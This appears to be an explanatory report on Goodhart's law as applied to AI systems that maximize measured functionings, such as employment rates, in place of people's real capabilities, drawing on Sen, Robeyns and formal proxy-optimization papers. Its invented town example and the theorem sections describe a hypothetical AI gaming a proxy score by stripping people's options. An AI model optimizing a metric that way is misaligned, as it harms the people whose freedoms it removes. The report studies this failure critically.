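# Goodhart effects when AI optimizes functionings as proxies for capabilities

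## What capabilities and functionings are, and what Goodhart's law says

The capability approach is a framework in philosophy and economics for judging how well people's lives are going. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set it out in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used it to develop a theory of what governments owe their citizens. Its users judge lives by what people are really free to do and be, rather than by income or reported happiness. Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Roughly, the law is that a statistic which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people try to use it for control.

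Official records can't directly show how free a person is, so governments and companies count what people actually do and treat the count as a sign of what they could do. This often works well enough while the count is only a description. By Goodhart's law, the count tends to become a less reliable sign once somebody tries to raise it, and an AI system can pursue that goal more intensively than most offices can.

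### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as attending school, holding a job or being well nourished. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. (AI researchers use "capability" for what a system can do. Here the word always refers to people.)

The word "real" matters in that definition because a person can have a formal right without the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. A woman who lives close to the station may also lack the capability if she risks violence for voting. Someone who could easily vote but stays at home on election day has the capability without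 the functioning.

Counting what people own is not enough, because the same resource benefits some people more than others. The standard example is a bicycle, which people value mainly for getting places. A conversion factor is a condition that determines how much a person can get out of a resource. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, sorts these factors by source. Personal factors include physical condition and knowing how to ride, social factors include norms about whether women may cycle, and environmental factors include the state of the roads. Many of these factors can change. A person who cannot walk is much less restricted where wheelchairs are a right and buses have ramps than in a town with broken pavements and no wheelchairs, even though the impairment is the same.

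People have to convert laws into capabilities, just as they do bicycles. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, imagine a government that makes school compulsory until eighteen to expand young people's powers of thought and practical reason. The law may do little to expand those powers in a neighbourhood where people disapprove of schooling for older girls, or in a valley with no passable road to the school.

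A person's capability set is the set of all combinations of functionings open to her, of which she lives out one. Combinations matter because achieving one functioning can rule out another. A poor single parent in a country with few social services can feed her family by taking a job with long hours and a long commute, or she can stay home and give her children the care they need, but she cannot do both. A list of the individual functionings within her reach would include both without showing that she has to choose between them.

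One person's capabilities can also depend on what other people do. Robeyns, drawing on the economist Kaushik Basu, describes a family with enough money to send one child to university. The younger son has the capability to attend only if no older sibling has already gone.

### The same ideas in notation

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put these definitions into mathematics, partly so that ethicists and AI developers would have a common vocabulary. They start from Sen's notation and add a term for social conditions. Applied to the distant voter, the symbols work like this:

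| Symbol | Meaning | For the distant voter |
|---|---|---|
| x | a bundle of resources, information included | savings, a day off, knowing when the polls close |
| X | all the bundles she could practically obtain | what she would have after, say, paying for a seat in a car |
| c | her personal characteristics | health, eyesight, being able to read a ballot |
| s | the conditions of her society | roads, bus routes, norms about who votes |
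| f | one way of using the resources | travel and vote, or stay and work |
| F | all the ways of using them open to her | both of these and any others |
| b | the functionings that result | voted, and lost a day's pay |
| Q | every b within her reach | her capability set |

The achieved functionings are b = f(x; s, c), where b is a list with an entry for each functioning. The capability set is then

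Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F }

Her capability set contains a list describing the life that would result from each way of using each bundle of resources she could get. London and Heidari keep only the lists that bear on some plausible plan of life. The conversion factors are in c and s. At the moment of choice she picks x and f but cannot change c or s, although over the years she may change them by learning a language, joining a protest or moving away.

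For the single parent, let the first entry of b be 1 if she holds a job and the second be 1 if she cares for the children herself. Her Q contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1), because she cannot do both.

London and Heidari judge a person's freedom by the options she has before she chooses. These options make up Q, and b is the one she ends up with. Since Q can be full of miserable options, they also define a smaller set, Q*, which holds only the options that keep her above a minimum level in each of the basic capabilities. An interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s, and they consider it impermissible if it empties Q*, whatever else it achieves. They admit that this is a weak requirement. Someone may reasonably give up part of Q* in return for a benefit, and an interaction that leaves many options in Q* may still be wrong because it blocks the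 life the person has settled on. From there they go on to define coercion and paternalism. They also warn against turning the model into software that certifies compliance, which they expect would run into serious ethical and technical difficulties.

The idea of a minimum draws heavily on Nussbaum, who defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment. She wants governments to guarantee every citizen a threshold level of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen refuses to fix such a list in advance and leaves the choice of capabilities to public reasoning in the communities concerned.

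### Why official statistics record functionings

To publish Q, a statistical office would need to know each citizen's resources, the resources she could obtain, her health and skills, and the norms and roads around her. It would then have to work out the many lives she could have led but didn't, which left no trace, whereas functionings leave evidence such as a name in an attendance book, a payslip or a child's weight on a clinic scale. Clerks in two districts can count a functioning in the same way, and a ministry can compare this year with last. Sen accepted that functionings are nearly always easier to observe than capabilities.

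Measures of functionings also improve on measures of income. Robeyns cites work by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a Chilean household survey to test whether income could stand in for basic education, health and child nutrition. Income alone did not significantly explain the shortfalls in any of them. A government that wants to know whether children are well nourished learns more by weighing them than by asking what their parents earn. The case for measuring functionings is even stronger for infants, because they cannot choose whether to eat, so the functioning is itself the right thing to measure rather than a proxy for a capability.

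Inferring adults' capabilities from their functionings requires an assumption, which Robeyns notes many empirical researchers make. A sensible rule for comparing groups is to treat a gap in functionings as a gap in capabilities unless someone can give a plausible reason why members of one group would systematically choose differently. Robeyns quotes Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, who distinguish three kinds of cases. In the first, nobody would choose the outcome, such as being assaulted, so a difference in rates is a difference in capability. In the second, preferences may differ, but a policymaker can reasonably set that aside. In the third, the researcher needs more evidence before drawing any conclusion, because the same outcome can result from choice or deprivation, as with fasting and starving.

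Unpaid care work shows how hard that evidence is to collect. A daughter may look after a parent gladly, or out of duty because nobody else will do it. Researchers could define the capability more carefully, as being able to provide care while having a decent alternative to providing it oneself. Robeyns thinks this definition is sound, and that researchers can apply it in interviews and fieldwork but usually not in large-scale surveys. Large surveys therefore still record who provides care rather than who has this capability.

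### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several measures of money, and each country chose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), by the British economist Charles Goodhart. An oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

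At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The paper is easiest to find in its 1984 reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*, which describes Britain's troubled experience with the monetary system it adopted in 1971. Goodhart later connected the joke to the economist Robert Lucas's more rigorous argument that people change their behaviour when the rules that govern them change. He added that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen hitting it, so they may ignore others gaming the figures.

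The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. The second claim, about the processes themselves, goes further than Goodhart's. One of Campbell's examples is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers under pressure to raise it can leave complaints unrecorded until they have solved them, which makes the rate inaccurate. The pressure can also distort criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably never committed. Campbell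 took this evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the spread of audits through British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the wording from Goodhart to Strathern through a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin. Strathern was talking about examination results, according to the glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo.

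### Proxies, targets and optimization pressure

An indicator is a recorded quantity that people use to judge how things are going. It is a proxy when it stands in for something they value but cannot record, and it becomes a target when someone tries to raise it for its own sake or for a reward. The same number can change roles even if people collect it in the same way. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but poor ones once the scores became the goal. In Texarkana, contractors whose fee depended on pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers.

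Optimization pressure is how hard a person, an institution or an AI system searches for ways to raise the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi express this mathematically as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Optimizing means keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and more pressure means a higher m. A high M can come from a high G or a large ξ, and a Goodhart effect is the loss of the link between M and G as m rises. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term only for the range where further optimization stops helping or begins to do harm, and they identify several ways this can happen.

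An AI system can set m much higher than an office with a quota usually does. The office tries a handful of methods and eases off once it meets the quota. Some of its staff know what the number is for and will refuse to enrol nonexistent children. A system trained only to maximize the score has no quota to stop at, and its objective doesn't include the number's purpose. It can compare a huge number of options, adjust after every recorded result, and apply whatever works to millions of people at once. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best tenth of options puts m about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and keeping only the best one in a million puts it about 4.8 above.

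This argument rests on how the two work, and it has exceptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi observe that the capacity to optimize has grown along with machine learning models, but they do not compare a model with a bureaucracy. People can go to terrible lengths to raise a number without any machine. Campbell's gravest case is the body count in Vietnam, which gave army units a reason to kill people to raise the count. An AI system that searches weakly or stops at a modest score may optimize less aggressively than a frightened official.

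The indicator, say school enrolment, is one entry in the list b. People care about Q, the whole set of lives a person could lead, but the score doesn't include it. A system that acts on people's resources, skills or surroundings changes X, c or s, and therefore Q, whether or not anyone measures Q. The question is what happens to Q when a machine maximizes one entry in b.

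## Why what people do does not reveal what they could have done

Even if a statistical office had perfect records of every citizen's achieved functionings, b, it could not determine anyone's capability set, Q, from them. Sen's best-known illustration compares two hungry people.

### Fasting and starving

In his Cambridge lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagined two starving people who are equally undernourished. The woman is very poor and has no alternative, while the man is very religious and has chosen not to eat. He is "choosing to starve whereas the poorer starver is exercising no such choice", so we describe him, but not her, as fasting. Their entries for nourishment in b are identical, but his Q contains a well-fed life and hers does not, so a food parcel would help her but not him.

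Sen returned to the example of fasting in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), where he described it as "choosing to starve when one does have other options" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

One person's options can also change while the record of what they do stays the same. In the Cambridge lectures, Sen supposed that he could choose among four ways of life, A, B, C and D, and that he chose A. If B, C and D then became unavailable, he would go on living A, as he would have done anyway. Some people would say that he had lost nothing, but Sen thought it reasonable to say that his living standard had fallen somewhat. On either view, his functionings, b, are the same before and after.

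Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) gives the example of Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians force her to stay indoors, an observer can see that her behavior has changed. If they order her to go out, she does exactly what she would have chosen to do, so an observer would record an evening out whether she was ordered out or chose to go. Sen still counts the order as a violation of her freedom, because of how the outcome came about.

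### What a record of functionings leaves open

By definition, the combination of functionings a person achieves, b, is one member of their capability set, Q. Someone who knows b therefore knows only that Q contains b, so Q could be any set that includes b.

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, give the example of a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida. He may have decided against the trip, he may not have had the money, or the United States may have refused him a visa. Suppose that these are three different people, and that there is a second possible destination, Italy, which costs money but requires no visa:

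| Person | Where the record puts them | Money to travel | US visa | Places within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Poland | yes | yes | Poland, Italy, Florida |
| Marek | Poland | yes | no | Poland, Italy |
| Piotr | Poland | no | no | Poland |

With three possible places to live, a record that someone lives in Poland is consistent with four sets of options: Poland alone, Poland with either of the others, and all three. With ten possible ways of life, a record of the one a person leads is consistent with 512 sets of options.

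More data can reveal more of the options a person had. If Anna flies to Florida next summer, that will show that she was able to go. Over the years, a researcher could list everything Anna has evidently been able to do, and if her circumstances hadn't changed, that list would be a minimum for her Q. But no number of observations can show that an option was missing. If Piotr never leaves Poland, his record will look just like that of a contented man who has plenty of money and hates flying.

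To infer "he couldn't go" from "he never went", the researcher has to know something about what Piotr wanted. If he would certainly have gone to Florida given the chance, and he didn't go, then Florida was not in his Q. Much of the practical work on capabilities depends on premises like this, and some are much safer to assume than others.

### Inferring the options people did not take

One method is to look at what similar people do. If other Polish electricians of Piotr's age and income take holidays in Florida, perhaps he could too. But it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Sen reported signs that rural girls in India were more undernourished than boys from the same village, and sometimes from the same family. A researcher who matched children by village and household income would treat a brother and sister as equivalent, and would conclude that the girl could have eaten as well as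 the boy did. Matching by sex as well would fix this mistake, but the researcher would first have to suspect that sex made a difference.

The method also fails when one person's choice removes another person's option, as in the family that could send only one child to university. Schokkaert's *The capabilities approach* describes a related problem in markets. When only two people trade with each other, one can have more of a good only if the other gives it up, even though at given prices each seems free to buy anything within her budget. The problem is less severe in a market with many buyers, where one person's choices barely affect prices.

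When nobody in a group does something, comparing its members with one another can't show whether they could have done it. Comparing them with another group requires assuming that both groups want the same things.

A second method avoids observing choices altogether and works out Q from people's resources and conversion factors. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, gives a deliberately simple example of someone who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. If he cycles, he gets around but burns energy, and ends up moderately nourished. If he leaves the bicycle at home, he is well nourished but stays where he is. His capability set therefore has two members:

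Q = { (moderately nourished, transported), (well nourished, stationary) }

This works because Saith stipulated every relevant fact. A real person owns many more things and can use each in several ways, and the researcher needs the conversion factors for every use. For nourishment alone, Sen lists metabolic rate, body size, pregnancy, breast-feeding, disease, climate, hard physical work, and the use of food for entertaining and festivals. He describes two poor people, one of whom earns and eats more than the other but is more undernourished because he has a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism. An analyst who compared their incomes or purchases would wrongly conclude that he was the better nourished of the two.

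Household surveys add to the problem because they record what food a family buys but not who eats it. Schokkaert found almost no empirical research that used a full model of how resources, circumstances and psychology together produce people's choices. Even a complete list of Natasha's money, health and shoes would not include the guardians at the door.

### Satisfaction and adaptive preferences

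Asking people whether they are satisfied with their lives is much easier than finding out what they could have done. Someone who badly wanted an option they lacked would presumably complain, so contentment looks like a sign that nothing important is missing.

People can stop wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In his lectures, Sen described someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He argued that oppressed people "come to lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people desire with easy confidence. They may value those things just as highly but have given up hope of getting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* adds that people who are objectively very sick may say, and believe, that their health is fine.

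Robeyns contrasts two accounts of what counts as adaptation. In the political theorist Jon Elster's account, a person unconsciously downgrades something unattainable to relieve the pain of wanting it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. This account does not depend on whether the grapes would have been good for the fox. The philosopher Serene Khader instead defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would not have arisen in better conditions.

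There is some evidence that adaptation affects choices as well as feelings. Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed a group of people born in Britain that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experiences of inequality strongly influenced whether they stayed. A low staying-on rate among poor teenagers could therefore mean either that they lack the option or that they have it but have learned not to want it. Burchardt considers such a systematic pattern unjust even when the option exists.

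It is unclear how common adaptation is. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for it, though he thought the findings were hard to interpret. Khader warns that outsiders are prone to see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A woman who says she does not want paid work may have adapted to being kept at home, or she may find the available jobs unappealing.

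Dissatisfaction can mislead too. Robeyns mentions a long-standing finding in criminology that people's fear of crime does not match their actual risk. Residents can feel less safe even as crime falls. They are then freer to walk home at night than before, but less happy about doing so.

Satisfaction still matters. Sen counts happiness as valuable in itself, and a complaint is often the quickest way to discover an obstacle. But contentment is weak evidence about Q, and weakest for people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. Some surveys ask people directly what they are able to do. This is better, but someone who has adapted may wrongly believe that she lacks an option.

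### Refined functionings

Sen suggested putting the missing information into the description of the functioning. Choosing A when B is available then counts as a different "refined" functioning from choosing A when B is not. In this report's notation, a refined functioning is the pair (b, Q). Fasting and starving both involve undernourishment, but Q includes eating only for the person who is fasting. Schokkaert mentions a lighter version, in which exercising choice over what one eats becomes a separate entry in b. Sen reasoned that choosing is itself something people do, so a sufficiently rich account of what a person does already includes some of her freedom.

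The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks that evaluation should be based on pairs consisting of a person's achieved functionings, b, and their capability set, Q. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Capabilities, functionings and refined functionings*, disputes a common argument for looking only at capability sets, which is that a set contains at least as much information as an achievement. As Saith points out, two people with the same capability set can end up with different functionings, so Q does not determine b, even though b is always in Q. Knowing b is not enough to determine Q either.

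Two sisters who had the same options may end up with different lives, one healthy with plenty of friends and the other ill and isolated. Judged by their capability sets, they are equally well off. Schokkaert argues that only someone who holds people fully responsible for their choices could accept that verdict. He finds that view harsh, given how limited people's ability to make decisions often is. It is harsher still over a lifetime, because choices someone made at eighteen may still restrict her options at sixty. He also describes a case in which a person with a larger set ends up with less of everything than a person with a smaller one. Ranking the two by options contradicts ranking them by results, and an evaluator who has only one of the rankings will never notice. Basu and López-Calva likewise say that an assessment needs at least the set and the option the person chose from it.

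Sen's answer is to count only what a person is actually able to achieve. If the ill sister's upbringing left her bad at making decisions, then her capability set was smaller than it looked. Schokkaert doubts that researchers can do this yet, because economists have not settled how to compare capability sets, and he considers refined functionings more promising for empirical work. Elsewhere, Fleurbaey goes further and argues that functionings can capture every relevant aspect of freedom. He would count speaking and travelling freely as functionings, and use a person's education, income and social relations to judge whether her freedoms were real or merely formal. Schokkaert replies that such indicators are indirect, so researchers still have to work out how each one affects a person's choices.

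Fleurbaey is persuasive about what evaluators should care about. His proposal still leaves them with the problem of observing Q, which is half of every pair, but it can make that problem smaller. An evaluator can tell a person who is fasting from one who is starving without listing all the lives each could have led. Knowing whether food was within reach is enough, and a full larder is good evidence that it was.

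### When functionings are good enough

Sen was willing to work with plain functionings. In the 1985 lectures he described a conflict between relevance and usability. A measure is relevant if it captures the richness of the idea of a good life, and usable if it requires only information that people can collect and compare. William Petty, a pioneer of economic statistics, faced the same conflict in the seventeenth century. He wanted to show how well the king's subjects were living, including their safety and happiness, but in practice he concentrated on measuring national income.

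Sen objected to putting usability above everything else. "Why must we reject being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong?" he asked. He was criticising the use of gross national product (GNP), the standard measure of a country's income. The World Bank's growth rates for China and India between 1960 and 1982, combined with its figures for their incomes per head in 1982, implied that India had been much richer than China in 1960. But the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that China was about 20 per cent ahead in 1958. Comparing functionings was simpler and more informative. Life expectancy was sixty-seven years in China and fifty-five in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians.

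Sen concluded that concentrating on functionings is "to a great extent, right", though not fully right. Famine is the clearest case for it. Few people fast by choice, and they would not all start when a harvest fails, so a relief agency can safely assume that the hungry would eat if they could. Functionings are also a good guide in Sen's evidence on the treatment of women and girls in India, who used medical services less than men and boys and died at higher rates at most ages below thirty-five. No plausible difference in preferences would explain those deaths.

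High averages are also informative, because a whole population seldom does well by accident. Life expectancy cannot reach sixty-seven unless most people are able to get enough food and avoid or survive common infections. But Sen noted that China had suffered a major famine between 1959 and 1961 and did not give its citizens access to varied sources of news, so a long average life did not guarantee other freedoms. High averages are also weaker evidence of what people are able to do when a government can order the outcome, which is much easier for class attendance than for long life.

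Some achievements matter whether or not anyone chose them. Robeyns points out that people need some functionings, such as mental health and a basic education, before they can choose well among the rest. What one person can achieve can also depend on what others achieve. A parent can protect a child fully against measles only if enough other parents have their own children vaccinated. If all the other parents could do so but none did, the child would be at risk.

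How much a functioning reveals about people's options depends largely on whether nearly everyone who had the option would take it. Nearly everyone would choose to be adequately nourished, to survive childhood, and to be free from assault and preventable disease. When people lack one of these, it is reasonable to conclude that they had no real opportunity to have it. Having one is less informative because it shows little about a person's other options, as when a prison keeps its inmates well fed.

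Employment is much weaker evidence of what people could have done. A woman with a job may have preferred it to several alternatives, or she may have taken it because her children would otherwise go hungry. A woman without one may be studying, caring for a parent or unable to find work. A high marriage rate may likewise include many people who married gladly and many who could not refuse. Product use is also poor evidence. Someone may open an app every day because she prefers it to the alternatives, because her employer insists or because her bank has closed its local branch. People with plenty of good options make different choices about work, marriage and products, so we can't tell from a high or low rate how many people had a choice.

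## Two ways to raise an indicator: adding options and removing them

The employment rate rises when jobs become available to people who want them, but also when life without a job gets worse. The first change adds to people's capability sets, while the second takes away from them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 60 have jobs. The other 40 are 15 parents who cannot work because they cannot afford childcare, 12 students living on a study allowance, 8 carers living on a care allowance while looking after a relative, and 5 people who are too ill to work. The students and carers could all find jobs but prefer what they are doing.

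The town can afford only one of two policies. If it funds childcare, ten of the parents will take jobs and five will choose to stay at home. If it ends the study and care allowances, all 20 recipients will have to take jobs. To keep money out of the comparison, suppose both policies have the same net cost because ending the allowances takes a lot of administration. In reality, ending them would probably save money, which would make that policy even more attractive to anyone trying to raise the rate on a budget.

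| Group | Number | Now | If the town funds childcare | If the town ends the allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | working | working | working |
| Parents | 15 | at home | 10 working, 5 at home | at home |
| Students | 12 | studying | studying | working |
| Carers | 8 | caring | caring | working |
| People too ill to work | 5 | not working | not working | not working |
| Employment rate | | 60% | 70% | 80% |

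An AI system whose only objective is the employment rate would end the allowances. Funding childcare gives 15 parents an option they lacked and takes nothing from anyone. Ending the allowances raises the rate without giving anybody a job they couldn't already have had. It works by option removal, which means taking away or worsening the alternatives to the measured functioning. Besides the 20 recipients, some of the 60 workers also lose, because they might one day have gone back to college or stopped work to look after a dying parent. They go on working as before, so the records don't show their loss.

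The count of eighty people with jobs is also correct, so this is a different problem from an indicator that is wrong because of errors in the data.

The rate can't distinguish the two policies if each person takes a job whenever she thinks the best life open to her with a job is better than the best one without. Improving the first life by some amount then has the same effect on her decision as worsening the second by that amount. But she gets whichever life is better, so the improvement can't leave her worse off, and the worsening can't leave her better off.

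This argument assumes that people choose well, and sometimes they don't. A student who is wasting years on a hopeless course might later be glad of the push to leave. London and Heidari allow for such cases by separating a person's considered plan of life from passing preferences that may conflict with it. They also point out that the same activity can matter to people in different ways. For one person, fishing is part of what makes life good, while for another it is one of several ways to enjoy nature. One carer might be content to pay for a good nurse, while another thinks that looking after her mother herself is the most important thing she will ever do. The employment rate doesn't distinguish between such cases among the 20 recipients.

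### Why a partial score drives down whatever it omits

The employment example has two policies and one omitted good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about n features of the world but gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up resources, so they can't all increase without limit. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

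Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have reached the proxy's maximum.

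This can happen whenever the system has a use for the resources that the missing features take up, even if removing those features is not one of its goals.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible true value is 20, with each feature at 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each. If the other two have fallen to zero, true value is only about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two features the proxy includes.

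The first trades make a person better off, but as she gets more of a feature, each further increase usually benefits her less relative to what she gives up for it. A system that keeps trading one feature for another will therefore tend to continue past the point where the trade is worth making.

The first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the missing features might matter very little. To guarantee harm, they add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any standard you set, a world pushed far enough in any direction either needs more resources than are available or falls below that standard. They prove that under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some missing feature can fall low enough.

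### When maximizing the proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, x and y, both at least zero. (These symbols are separate from the earlier notation for resources and functionings.) A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Among feasible states, true value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

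Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6. There are some unused resources, so the system can raise x to 3.58 without touching y. After that it has to give up y to get more x:

| y | Highest affordable x | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last whole unit of y raises x by less than 0.08, but a system that maximizes x will still give it up. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

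If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, it ends in the same place, but the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, so maximizing the proxy is better than doing nothing. It is still wasteful, because the system could have raised x to 4, left y at 2, and stopped at a total of 6.

In Neth's version, x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither paper applies the model to functionings, but it can represent that problem too. If x is the measured functioning, such as employment, and y is the breadth of people's options, a system that maximizes employment pushes the breadth of options to its minimum. Whether people end up worse off than before depends on where they started.

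The example shows why Neth thinks compactness is too weak. The condition holds in both cases, but starting from (2, 2) there is no overall loss, because y cannot fall below zero. The theorem guarantees harm only if the features missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Breadth of options may not be able to, because everyone alive has at least one way of life open to her, and that sets a floor. So the theorem does not show that maximizing employment would make things arbitrarily bad, and how bad they could get depends on how bad it is to be at the floor.

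Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Suppose we map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1, keeping every state in the same order. Compactness now fails, because every state within the resource limit has a value above 0 and the condition doesn't include the limits on how low each feature can go. Yet the system behaves as before, and someone who started at (3, 3) still ends up worse off.

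Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every affordable state that maximizes true value, at least one of the features missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy never gives the best result. Neth defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would be unlikely to leave every absent party with nothing.

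The Actual Balance condition holds if some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y at zero has a total above 4.25, and it fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance is a useful condition for judging capabilities because it requires only a ranking. We have to judge that full employment with no alternatives would be worse than what people have now, but not how many jobs a given range of options is worth. That ranking is easy to accept in a country where most people can study, retire or leave a bad employer. It is less obvious in a very poor place, where people have few options to lose and a wage might prevent starvation.

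### When options and outcomes grow together

The first theorem assumes that features compete, so that giving up some of one always frees resources for another, but options and outcomes often don't compete. Funding childcare raised employment and gave parents more options. Wages let people do things they otherwise couldn't afford, and healthier people can work more and choose among more kinds of life. If every way of raising employment also broadened people's options, maximizing employment would not reduce those options.

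But a system seeking the highest score won't stop when it runs out of policies like these. In the invented town, funding childcare and ending the allowances would together bring the employment rate to 90 per cent, so a system with enough money would do both. Similarly, in Neth's example, the system can raise x without reducing y while there are unused resources, but once they are gone it starts reducing y to raise x further.

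Options also draw people away from work, which the model leaves out. The town's students lower the employment rate because they are in class instead of at work, and they would do so even if their allowances cost nothing. Removing an option that nobody uses, such as an allowance for full-time stamp collecting with no applicants, would not raise the rate. The pressure to remove options is therefore strongest for those that people prefer to a job.

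Adding breadth of options to the score may not solve the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that include every feature people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state where no feature can increase without another falling. But if people consider even one of these states terrible, some proxy of this kind will lead to it. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant system trained to optimize both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong trade-off between them. It serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

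In a milder case using Neth's numbers, the proxy gives x nine times the weight of y, and the system ends at about (4.17, 1), with a true value of 5.17. This is better than when the proxy ignores y, but worse than leaving the world at (3, 3).

These results show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely a designer is to pick one. They also depend on which combinations of features are possible. Cross and colleagues find that in some "sturdy" cases, which they consider unnatural, no proxy of this kind is guaranteed to end below the best result. An example would be a world where the state with the most employment also had the broadest options.

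Another limitation is that the first theorem describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes or what happens on the way. An employment office that improves its figures for two years may do only good in that time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that the system controls everything that matters, but courts and voters may prevent a real system from abolishing an allowance. In Neth's example, a law that kept y from falling below 2 would leave the system at (4, 2), with a total of 6. That is no worse than the starting point of (3, 3), though still short of the best result. Both papers discuss other remedies, such as changing the proxy along the way.

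### The same problem with employees

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, in favour of the basic skills on the test. The critics thought a fixed salary would be better.

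Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best employment contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. This is true when a job is worthless unless the employee puts some effort into a task that nobody can measure, and effort on one task comes at the expense of the others. Any bonus for the measured task would then draw all her effort to it.

But if the tasks help each other, the conclusion changes. In their formula for the best bonus on the measured task, the numerator is

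B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is positive if working on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂, which is positive, is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the numerator is 0.5 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is −0.5. So if teaching pupils to read also makes it easier to teach them to think, the school should reward reading results more strongly. It also matters how far raising employment helps raise options, and vice versa.

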